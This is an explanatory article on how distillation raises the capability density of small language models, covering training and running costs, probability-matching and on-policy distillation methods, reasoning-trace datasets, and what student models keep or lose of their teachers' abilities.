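# Distillation and the rising capability density of small language models

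## What are distillation and capability density, and which costs do they change?

Small language models now match models many times their size from only months before. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters (*Introducing Inkling-Small*, 2026). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. In November the company released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion. Inkling 2 Mini scores 20 on the Intelligence Index, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026). Inkling-Small, though ten times larger, scores about 13. That figure is calculated from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), which lists Inkling 2 Small at 31, 18 points above Inkling-Small.

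The index combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version in October, the leading model scored 58, so neither Inkling model is near the frontier. But Inkling 2 Mini needs only about 20 gigabytes of memory. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the company's researchers ran it offline on a laptop during a flight, and it built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes.

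One explanation for such gains is distillation, training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Capability density measures the gains as ability per parameter. Both matter for safety because a model that fits on a laptop is much harder to supervise than one that needs a data center.

### What it takes to train a model and to run it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and longest phase of training, it predicts trillions of tokens, each from the ones before it, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to improve the predictions. This phase produces a base model. Further training on instructions, worked reasoning or another model's outputs turns the base model into something people can use.

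Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. A standard estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

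Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters, the "active" ones, process any given token. For these models, the formula uses the active count. Inkling, the larger sibling of Inkling-Small, has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active, and its developer trained it on 45 trillion tokens (Simon Willison, *Inkling*, 2026). The estimate is therefore 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is rough because some of those tokens encode images, audio and video, and the calculation may leave out later phases of training.

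Running a model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Memory depends on the total number of parameters, because the computer normally has to hold all of them, active or not. Computation and memory can therefore move in opposite directions, as they did between two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, while its successor, Qwen3.6-27B, has 27 billion and uses all of them on every token. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* gives Alibaba's scores, which put the smaller model slightly ahead on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (77.2 against 76.2), and well ahead on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (59.3 against 52.5). The files shrank from 807 gigabytes to 55.6, and Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, tried a compressed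 version of 16.8 gigabytes that stores each parameter less precisely. But the computation per token rose by more than half, because the number of active parameters went from 17 billion to 27 billion.

The number of tokens a model writes before it finishes matters as much. Inkling-Small averages about 37,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, and Inkling 2 Mini about 152,000. Inkling 2 Mini also sends each token through its middle layers three times, which brings its effective active parameter count to 5.4 billion, against 12 billion for Inkling-Small. Artificial Analysis multiplies active parameters by output tokens as a proxy for the arithmetic done per task. By this measure, Inkling 2 Mini needs less hardware to hold it and can run on a laptop, but does about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per task as Inkling-Small, which is ten times its size.

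Inkling 2 Mini and the Qwen models just described are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, run the models and train them further. Users of a proprietary model send their requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor their use and close their accounts.

### Distillation and capability density

A student model can learn from the probabilities its teacher assigns to each possible next token, or from text the teacher has generated. Thinking Machines used the second method in the final training phase of Inkling, with data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling is a large model, with 975 billion parameters. Distillation is often used to make small models, but its definition doesn't require the student to be smaller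 than the teacher.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) introduced the term capability density, which is a model's effective parameter size divided by its actual parameter count. The effective parameter size is the number of parameters that a model from a reference family, built alike in different sizes, would need to match the given model's score. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. The paper found that the highest density among open base models doubled about every 3.3 months.

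Density is a ratio of sizes and does not show how a developer achieved it. A dense model may have had a strong teacher, better data, or far more training text than usual. The figure also depends on the choice of tests. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team compared a later 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B, with Anthropic's proprietary Claude Opus 4.6. The small model scored higher on the programming test SWE-bench Pro (61.7 against 53.4), though the two scores come from different test setups. It scored well below Opus on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (30.8 against 40.0).

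Another problem is that developers tune models to well-known tests, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, considers more likely with small open models. When the October version of the Intelligence Index moved most of the weight to private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best proprietary and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. This may reflect such tuning, though harder tests alone could produce some of the widening. Still, the comparison between the two Inklings is more reliable because it uses the newer version.

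### Three costs

Much of the disagreement about small models comes from using "cost" for three different things. The first-time cost is the cost of reaching a capability when no better model exists to learn from. The copying cost is the cost of reproducing that capability once a teacher model exists. The running cost is the cost of using the capability.

Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million to train the first model that can audit a company's accounts, and each audit costs $10 in computing. These numbers, and those that follow, are invented. The laboratory starts selling access, and a rival collects many of the model's finished audits and trains a small student model on them, for $1 million in all. The student does each audit for 10 cents. Then the rival publishes the student's weights. Later, someone finds a better way to train such models from scratch.

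| Stage | First-time cost | Copying cost | Running cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first model exists, but nobody outside has access | $100 million | no route yet | $10 |
| A rival distills it into a small student | $100 million | $1 million | $0.10 |
| The rival publishes the student's weights | $100 million | the price of a download | $0.10 |
| A better training method appears | $20 million | the price of a download | $0.10 |

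In this story, the first-time cost, which is what a laboratory without a teacher has to pay, stays the same until the new training method is introduced. The student costs a hundredth as much to make and run as the original, but the rival could not have made it before the $100 million model existed, because there would have been no audits to learn from. An observer who looked only at the student's $1 million cost might wrongly conclude that auditing had been a $1 million capability from the start.

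Running costs can also fall without any change in model size. Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B have almost the same number of parameters and the same score of 20, so their density by total parameter count is about equal. According to Artificial Analysis, the Inkling model costs $0.59 per task and the Qwen model $3.53. Part of that difference reflects what providers charge, but the Qwen model also uses about 2.8 times as much compute. A small open model isn't always the cheapest choice, since OpenAI's proprietary GPT-6 Luna scores 28 on the index for $0.15 per task. A person who runs a weaker model at home may be paying extra for privacy, or to avoid relying on a provider that could close their account.

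### Two readings of the same trend

A cost floor is the least that anyone must spend to obtain a given capability, and each of the three costs has its own floor. One interpretation of the rise of small models is that distillation lowers the floor for dangerous capability, so people with modest budgets can obtain abilities that used to require a very large training run. Another is that distillation makes cheap copies of abilities that a large model had to reach first, so somebody must still pay for the large run before any copy can exist.

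Researchers in different fields define "dangerous" differently. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) defines it as the ability to carry out disinformation campaigns, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfake schemes on the scale of historical cases. Researchers on biological weapons or computer intrusion use other measures, and a result in one field does not apply to another.

Puri, a researcher at RAND, argues for something close to the first reading. Puri analyzed the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated how much computing each kind of campaign would need with models under 30 billion parameters. Ten V100s, an older Nvidia data-center chip, would supply more than the upper estimate for any campaign in the study, and a buyer could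 get them secondhand for thousands of dollars.

These are running costs, because the simulations start from a finished model that somebody else has trained. They also assume that a model of that size is good enough for the job, which Puri concedes is not fully proven. Puri's account of the trend also covers compressed parameters, software tools and longer reasoning at the time of use, so it does not isolate what distillation contributes. Puri makes a fair case that using certain harmful abilities has become cheap, but does not establish what it costs to develop them for the first time.

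The natural evidence for the second reading is that open-weight models keep reaching scores that proprietary models reached earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the most advanced open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. For models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months, using models released up to August 2025, and thought the real lag might be somewhat longer because of tuning to tests. Copying would produce a lag like this, but so would independent work by developers who have less money and adopt the same methods a little later. Telling the two apart takes experiments that remove the teacher and measure how much of the student's ability disappears.

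The readings are partly about different people. A criminal who wants a capability has no reason to care whether it is original or copied, and will get it the cheapest way available. Once a suitable teacher exists, the criminal faces only the copying cost, or the cost of a download if someone has already published a student. A government that wants to know when a dangerous ability will first appear has to look at the first-time cost instead. The first reading can therefore be right for the criminal and the second for the government. The stronger claim, that distillation also makes it cheaper to reach capabilities no model has had before, needs separate evidence.

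Rules based on training compute depend heavily on the answer. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute for treating a model as a systemic risk. By the estimate above, Inkling is just over that threshold. Artificial Analysis reported in *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) that Inkling-Small scored 40 to Inkling's 41 on the version of the index in use that July. Inkling-Small has 12 billion active parameters and would reach the threshold only after about 139 trillion training tokens, three times as many as Inkling was trained on. A model that uses 27 billion parameters on every token could train on about 60 trillion tokens and stay under the threshold.

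A rule of this kind may miss the first dangerous model entirely if small developers can reach dangerous abilities without a large teacher. If they can only copy, the rule still partly works, because the first model with the ability comes from a large training run. Regulators can see that run and test the resulting model, provided the developer is within their jurisdiction. The copies come later and fall below the threshold, which leaves perhaps a few months, based on the lags above, to prepare defenses.

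## How does a small model learn from a large one?

The effort needed to copy a model depends partly on how much of it the copier can see. A laboratory that owns the teacher can read the probability it assigns to every possible next token. A paying customer usually gets only the finished text, sometimes with the reasoning that came before it. Developers have methods for both situations and often use more than one on the same student.

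### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted the accuracy of very large networks, or of groups of networks, without the expense of running them for millions of users. So they trained a small network to reproduce the probabilities that the large one assigns to all possible answers, whereas ordinary training uses only the correct answer.

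A network of this kind first gives each possible answer a score, z. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a language model has to continue "She drank a cup of" and has only three candidates.

| | tea | coffee | soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability at temperature 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
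| Probability at temperature 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives the probabilities. Temperature 2 halves the scores before this calculation. The order of the candidates stays the same, but the less likely ones get a larger share of the probability and so have more influence on training.

The student uses the same temperature as the teacher during training, and its loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

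loss = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

Here p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Suppose two students both give "tea" 63% at temperature 2. One matches the teacher by giving "coffee" 23% and "soup" 14%, and the other swaps those two numbers. An ordinary training example with "tea" as the right answer would give both students the same loss. Measured against the teacher's probabilities, the loss is about 0.90 for the first student and about 0.95 for the second, so training raises the second student's probability for "coffee".

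When the correct answers are available, Hinton and colleagues recommend adding the ordinary loss, at temperature 1 and with a small weight λ:

total loss = (1 − λ) × T² × (loss against the teacher) + λ × (loss against the correct answer)

The factor T² compensates for softening the probabilities, which shrinks the gradients for the student's parameters to about 1/T² of their size. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

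The probabilities a teacher assigns to unlikely answers contain information about how it generalizes. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good image model assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The label "car" doesn't include this information. In the same way, when the teacher assigns 11% to "coffee" in a sentence about tea, the student learns that the two words can appear in the same place.

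Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at temperature 20. In another run, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognized 87% of the threes in the test, presumably because the large network's probabilities contained information about which other digits look a little like a 3. Raising the small network's tendency to answer "3" brought this to 98.6%, though the researchers used the test images to choose the size of the increase.

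A language model can learn this way at every token of a text. *Gemma 2* (2024), a report on a family of small open models from Google, gives the same cross-entropy formula without a temperature. The volume of data makes it difficult to keep a complete record of the probabilities. For the next version, Gemma 3, which has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, the record would hold 262,000 probabilities for each token of training text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling 256 of them at each position, favoring more likely tokens, and setting the rest to zero. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) reports that 12 can be enough.

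If the developers in the tea example always kept the top two candidates instead of sampling at random, the shares would become 88% and 12%, and the student would learn that soup never follows. With random sampling, soup turns up about 4% of the time.

To train a student to match the teacher's probabilities, a developer needs the teacher's parameters or a service that reports the probabilities. Outsiders have sometimes had access to some of these probabilities. For example, *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (2023) used an OpenAI service that returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. The student and teacher must also share a vocabulary, or the developer has to work out which tokens correspond.

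### Training on text the teacher wrote

If a developer can get only text from the teacher, they can collect its answers to many prompts and train the student to predict them token by token, as they would with human writing. The answers contain only the tokens the teacher produced, with no information about the alternatives at each position.

Researchers usually call this distillation too, although the probabilities are missing. There is a mathematical reason. If the teacher continued "She drank a cup of" a thousand times, it would write "tea" about 844 times, "coffee" 114 times and "soup" 42 times. The student's average loss over those thousand sentences is

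−(0.844 log q_tea + 0.114 log q_coffee + 0.042 log q_soup),

which is the probability-matching loss at temperature 1. Sampled text therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities and leads to the same objective, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out.

A long passage almost never occurs twice in the training data, so the student gets one draw from each set of probabilities and has to combine what it learns from similar passages, which is noisier. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes the full probabilities as a richer signal for this reason. The equivalence also fails when developers discard some of the teacher's answers, because the rest no longer represent what the teacher would usually write. "Distillation" then has a looser meaning, which is almost as old as the strict one. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) already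 used the word for any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a more convenient one.

The teacher can also write textbooks. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes Python code, on less than 7 billion tokens of data. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote just under a billion tokens of textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. The rest was human-written code, filtered using GPT-4's ratings of the educational value of about 100,000 samples. A simple classifier trained on these ratings selected which of the other files to keep.

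The base model solved 29% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, and 51% after training on the exercises. Experiments with a smaller version, of 350 million parameters, separate the effect of filtering the code from that of adding the textbooks. The smaller model solved 12% of the problems when trained on unfiltered code, 18% with filtered code and 20% with the textbooks added. At that stage, filtering human-written code helped more than adding newly written textbooks, though this is a single comparison on a very small model.

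Getting enough variety was difficult because a language model writes nearly the same textbook each time it receives the same request. Gunasekar and colleagues varied the topic and intended reader of the textbooks, and the function name in the exercises. For the next model, phi-1.5, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) used 20,000 topics to generate about 20 billion tokens. The model generating the text doesn't have to be a frontier model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used models such as Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, and started each text from keywords picked at random from web pages.

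By the end of 2024, generated text made up most of the training data for phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 types of generated text, totalling about 400 billion tokens. In one procedure, a model read existing code and wrote instructions that would have led to it, and the developers put the instructions before the code in the training text. In another, a model answered the same question several times. The developers discarded the question if all the answers agreed, because it was too easy, or if the answers were completely inconsistent. Otherwise, they treated the most common answer as correct.

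Abdin and colleagues also explain why such text may be easier to learn from than human text. A person may work out a problem elsewhere and write the final answer first, so a model trained on that page has to predict the answer before any of the steps. A language model generates each token from the ones before it.

Phi-4 scored 56.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while its teacher, GPT-4o, scored 50.6. Abdin and colleagues take this as evidence that their methods go beyond distillation. That is plausible because majority votes and tests of generated code can correct some of a teacher's mistakes. But phi-4 also learned from carefully selected human text, including tens of millions of problems and solutions.

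### Learning from reasoning traces

Many recent models write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace gives the student the teacher's method as well as its answer. To collect traces, developers need a service that displays them or a teacher they can run themselves.

The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its model R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software rewards correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then built a training set for smaller models. A partly trained version of R1 produced several responses to each prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It checked many of the answers with fixed rules and used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare others with reference answers. DeepSeek also removed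 responses that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because they were hard to read.

This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion, far fewer than the trillions used in the first phase of a model's training. DeepSeek then trained six existing open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on two or three passes through this data. It did not use reinforcement learning on the student models.

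A much smaller set can work too. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and obtained a trace for each from one of Google's Gemini models. They removed failed requests and badly formatted samples, which left 51,581 questions. They then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could answer, which left 24,496. They chose 1,000 of these across 50 subject areas, favoring questions with long traces.

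Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. A change to how the software ran the model, with no change to its parameters, raised the score to 56.7%. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software suppressed the stop marker and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work.

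How the examples were selected seems to have mattered. A thousand examples chosen at random gave a score of 36.7%. The full set of 59,000 gave 53.3%, but training on it took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. These comparisons are rough because the exam has only 30 questions, and the full set beat the selected examples by only one.

The researchers' automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the selected Gemini solutions correct. Examples of how to work through a hard problem evidently mattered more to the student's training than correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already acquired the ability to reason from the trillions of tokens in its earlier training, and that the 1,000 examples only activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the result in the same way. If this is right, the seven chip-hours of training brought out an ability in a model that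 somebody had already trained at much greater expense.

More data probably still helps. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on the 800,000 samples, scored 72.6% on the same exam, although it also had a different teacher. The researchers replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for a later version, s1.1 (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026).

Papers differ on whether to keep wrong answers in the training data. *DeepSeek-R1* describes discarding them, while s1 kept them as examples of reasoning. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a large set of generated science texts, argues that filtering out wrong answers wastes information, because the student never learns why those answers are wrong.

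### Grading the student's own text

A student trained on the teacher's text can accumulate errors when it writes on its own, because it then has to continue its own text instead of the teacher's. Suppose that at each token it has a 0.1% chance of writing something the teacher never would. Its chance of writing 500 tokens without such a slip is about 61%. Over 5,000 tokens, a little less than the average length of DeepSeek's samples, that chance falls below 1%. After the first slip, the student is continuing a text unlike those it was trained on, which makes another slip more likely.

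On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on text the student has written. ("Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning for the way a model chooses its next step.) In the simplest version:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that answer in a single forward pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each of the student's tokens, given the tokens before it.
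3. The training software gives each token a reward of log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
4. The software adjusts the student's parameters to make tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is log(0.05 / 0.5), or about −2.3. If the student gave it 40% and the teacher gives it 80%, the reward is about +0.7. The average reward over the student's own text, with its sign reversed, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that this measure penalizes the student for writing what the teacher would not, but not for leaving out some of what the teacher might write.

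The student now gets feedback in the situations its own mistakes create, and can learn how to recover from them. The feedback is also more detailed than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a long answer typically gets a single reward at the end. In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small student answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher gives low scores to the tokens that begin the misleading phrases, but not to the final answer, which is wrong but predictable from the preceding text.

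Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) directly compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. Both methods were applied to copies of the same 8-billion-parameter student, which had already learned from text generated by its teachers, and both used only mathematics and programming problems.

| Further training | AIME 2024 score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
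| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing, although the hours counted cover only this stage, not the teacher's training. The team also reports that distillation raised the share of problems the student could solve at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning did not raise it. On a 30-question exam, that increase is one more problem, so it is weak evidence that the student could solve a wider range of problems.

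Thinking Machines Lab later got similar results in its own tests and tried an extreme version with a single mathematics problem. The student wrote 5,120 answers, and the teacher graded every token. The teacher was a copy of the same base model with added reinforcement learning. The student came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024. With only one prompt, nearly everything the student learned must have come from the grades.

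On-policy distillation can only strengthen or weaken what the student already writes. If the student never produces a useful step, the teacher has nothing to reward, so developers normally train the student on the teacher's text first. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about research on how the method fails, describes the token-by-token version as "surprisingly brittle" on long tasks.

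On-policy distillation requires a teacher that can score text it did not write. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes three versions, which use the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, for the few tokens the student rates most likely, or only for the token the student wrote. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the second, with 16 tokens. The single-token version saves the most memory and communication, and developers of several recent open models have adopted it, according to *DIAL-OPD* (2026). All three versions are possible with an open-weight teacher, because anyone can run it and read its probabilities, but none are possible with a service that returns only text.

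Developers of models including Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have moved toward training on the student's own text, according to Fu, Huang and colleagues. Some developers use several teachers. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which each teacher specializes in one field and grades the student's answers in that field.

The teacher can even be the same size as the student. LMSYS (2026) used one version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to teach another to reason more briefly. The training ran on a single machine with eight GPUs, and the student's performance held up.

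### Pruning and quantization

Pruning and quantization also reduce the computing resources a model needs to run, but they work on an existing model's parameters and don't need a teacher. Pruning removes parts of the model, such as individual connections or whole layers. Quantization keeps all the parameters but stores each one less precisely. For example, the compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B that Simon Willison ran uses about 5 bits per parameter, down from about 16. Five bits can distinguish 32 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits.

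Quantization leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so capability density stays the same at best, and falls if the rounding hurts the model's scores. Pruning removes parameters, so it raises density if the scores fall by a smaller percentage than the parameter count.

Pruning or quantizing a model requires access to its parameters, so a customer who receives only text can't do either. Developers often combine pruning with distillation, using the original model as the teacher for its pruned version to recover some of the lost accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* did this repeatedly, pruning a little and then training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on a fixed set of texts. It used fixed texts because having the student write its own would have added a great deal of computing to every round.

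## What does the student keep of the teacher's abilities?

*DeepSeek-R1* reports the teacher's and students' scores on the same tests, which show how much ability survives at each size. R1, the teacher, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token. The four students below started as Qwen2.5 models and learned from DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. MATH-500 and AIME both test competition mathematics, but AIME is much harder.

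| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion student | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion student | 93.9% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion student | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion student | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 47% of its score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Even 47% overstates how much ability it keeps, because GPQA questions have four options and guessing would score 25%. R1 scores about 46 points above guessing, and the smallest student about 9.

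The smallest student beats Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AIME mathematics benchmark (28.9% against 16.0%) but scores about half as much on the GPQA science benchmark (33.8% against 65.0%). One likely reason is that a model can solve many mathematics problems with a fairly small set of rules and a good method, which the traces demonstrate repeatedly, while science questions also require many facts, most of which never appear in the traces.

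Two other factors help explain the students' high MATH scores. R1 solves almost every problem on this test, which leaves little room for differences between teacher and student to show. On AIME, which also tests mathematics, the smallest student loses nearly two-thirds of the teacher's score. The students could already do some mathematics before distillation. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that the model from which DeepSeek made its smallest student solved about 60% of the MATH problems.

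Estimates of the cost of copying a model by distillation therefore depend heavily on the test used. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes this point about the same students, and says it would be surprising if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

Early attempts to copy a leading model by training on its text went much worse. Even so, several groups that trained open models on ChatGPT's answers in 2023 reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed 90% of its quality.

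Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained base models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better.

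On standard tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, however, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training on ChatGPT's text | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

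The students had learned mostly style from the broad conversations. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained student 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for that student. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject, or didn't take the time to check, could easily mistake this style for accuracy.

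Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from its first phase of training, and that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation. But a company that wants to prevent copying still has reason to worry, because someone who wants only one narrow ability may need only a few thousand examples (last row of the table).

Reasoning traces probably explain part of the difference between these students and R1's. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a 14-billion-parameter one. The student scored 68.4% on MATH-500 before distillation, 67.8% after training on answers with their reasoning, and 31.4% after training on answers without it. Including the reasoning prevented a large loss but brought no gain, perhaps because the two models came from the same family and the student was already good at the test.

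But DeepSeek also used almost 30 times as many tokens as Gudibande and colleagues, discarded wrong answers, and started from base models that were much better at mathematics. It tested its students mainly on the kinds of problems that filled their training data, so their success is closer to the narrow imitation that already worked in 2023.

### Unfamiliar problems and long tasks

A student can match its teacher's test score and still behave differently elsewhere, because training only pushes it to agree with the teacher on the examples it sees. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) collects evidence of such differences. In one example, researchers rewrote the inputs to distilled programming models in ways that should not have changed the models' behavior. They found that student and teacher disagreed in up to 62% of cases, and that ordinary accuracy scores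 had missed these disagreements.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five of R1's students on freshly generated problems whose length they could control. In one task, the model had to add up n whole numbers between 0 and 100. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the list grew:

chance of success ≈ floor + (start − floor) × exp(−n / ν)

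Here ν, which sets how long a list the model can handle, was about 26 for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and 364 for the 70-billion one. If the chance of a correct answer starts at 100% and the floor is zero, the small student gets a sum of 50 numbers right 15% of the time, and the large one 87%. These rates match a 3.7% chance of a slip at each number for the small student and 0.3% for the large one. On a sum of two or three numbers, the two would score almost equally well.

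The same kind of decline appeared when the models had to check brackets, find an item in a list, or decide whether a string contained an odd number of ones. Laber and colleagues did not test R1 itself, so the results compare the students only with one another and do not measure how far they fall short of the teacher.

A student may also need to combine familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. To test this, Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, built an artificial arithmetic in which each operation used a random table to turn any two digits into a third. They first taught a model 20 operations and how to apply them in a chain, such as ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d. The teacher was a copy of this model that then learned to evaluate branching expressions, such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), where it has to return to the first result after working out the second.

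In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades text the student writes. Students trained this way solved 79% of problems whose branching pattern neither they nor the teacher had trained on, compared with 0.7% when the teacher was an unchanged copy with no branching skill. Both figures are averages over four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters.

The effect was much weaker on real mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen student went from 17.4% to 23.9% on 201 recent competition problems, a gain of 13 problems, while its teacher scored 43.8%. A student whose teacher had learned only facts about recent events gained four, so some of the 13 may not be due to the mathematics teacher. In all these experiments the teacher was the same size as the student, and a much smaller student might well keep less.

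There is less evidence about agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools. DeepSeek's comparison of its students includes no agent tasks. A student's small errors build up over long chains of reasoning, as *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) notes.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a method for estimating a teacher's reliability can overestimate its student's, because the student fails where the teacher would recover. Whether good calibration (confidence that matches accuracy) carries over to smaller agents is largely untested. The addition results suggest that the gap between student and teacher will be larger on long tasks than on short ones.

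### Facts and confidence

R1's students seem to have become less reliable on facts. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two tests of short factual questions. Models trained to reason only on a teacher's text, including DeepSeek's, tended to do worse than their counterparts. Four models that were also trained with reinforcement learning did better on both tests. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that R1's students with 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters gave false answers more often on three other tests.

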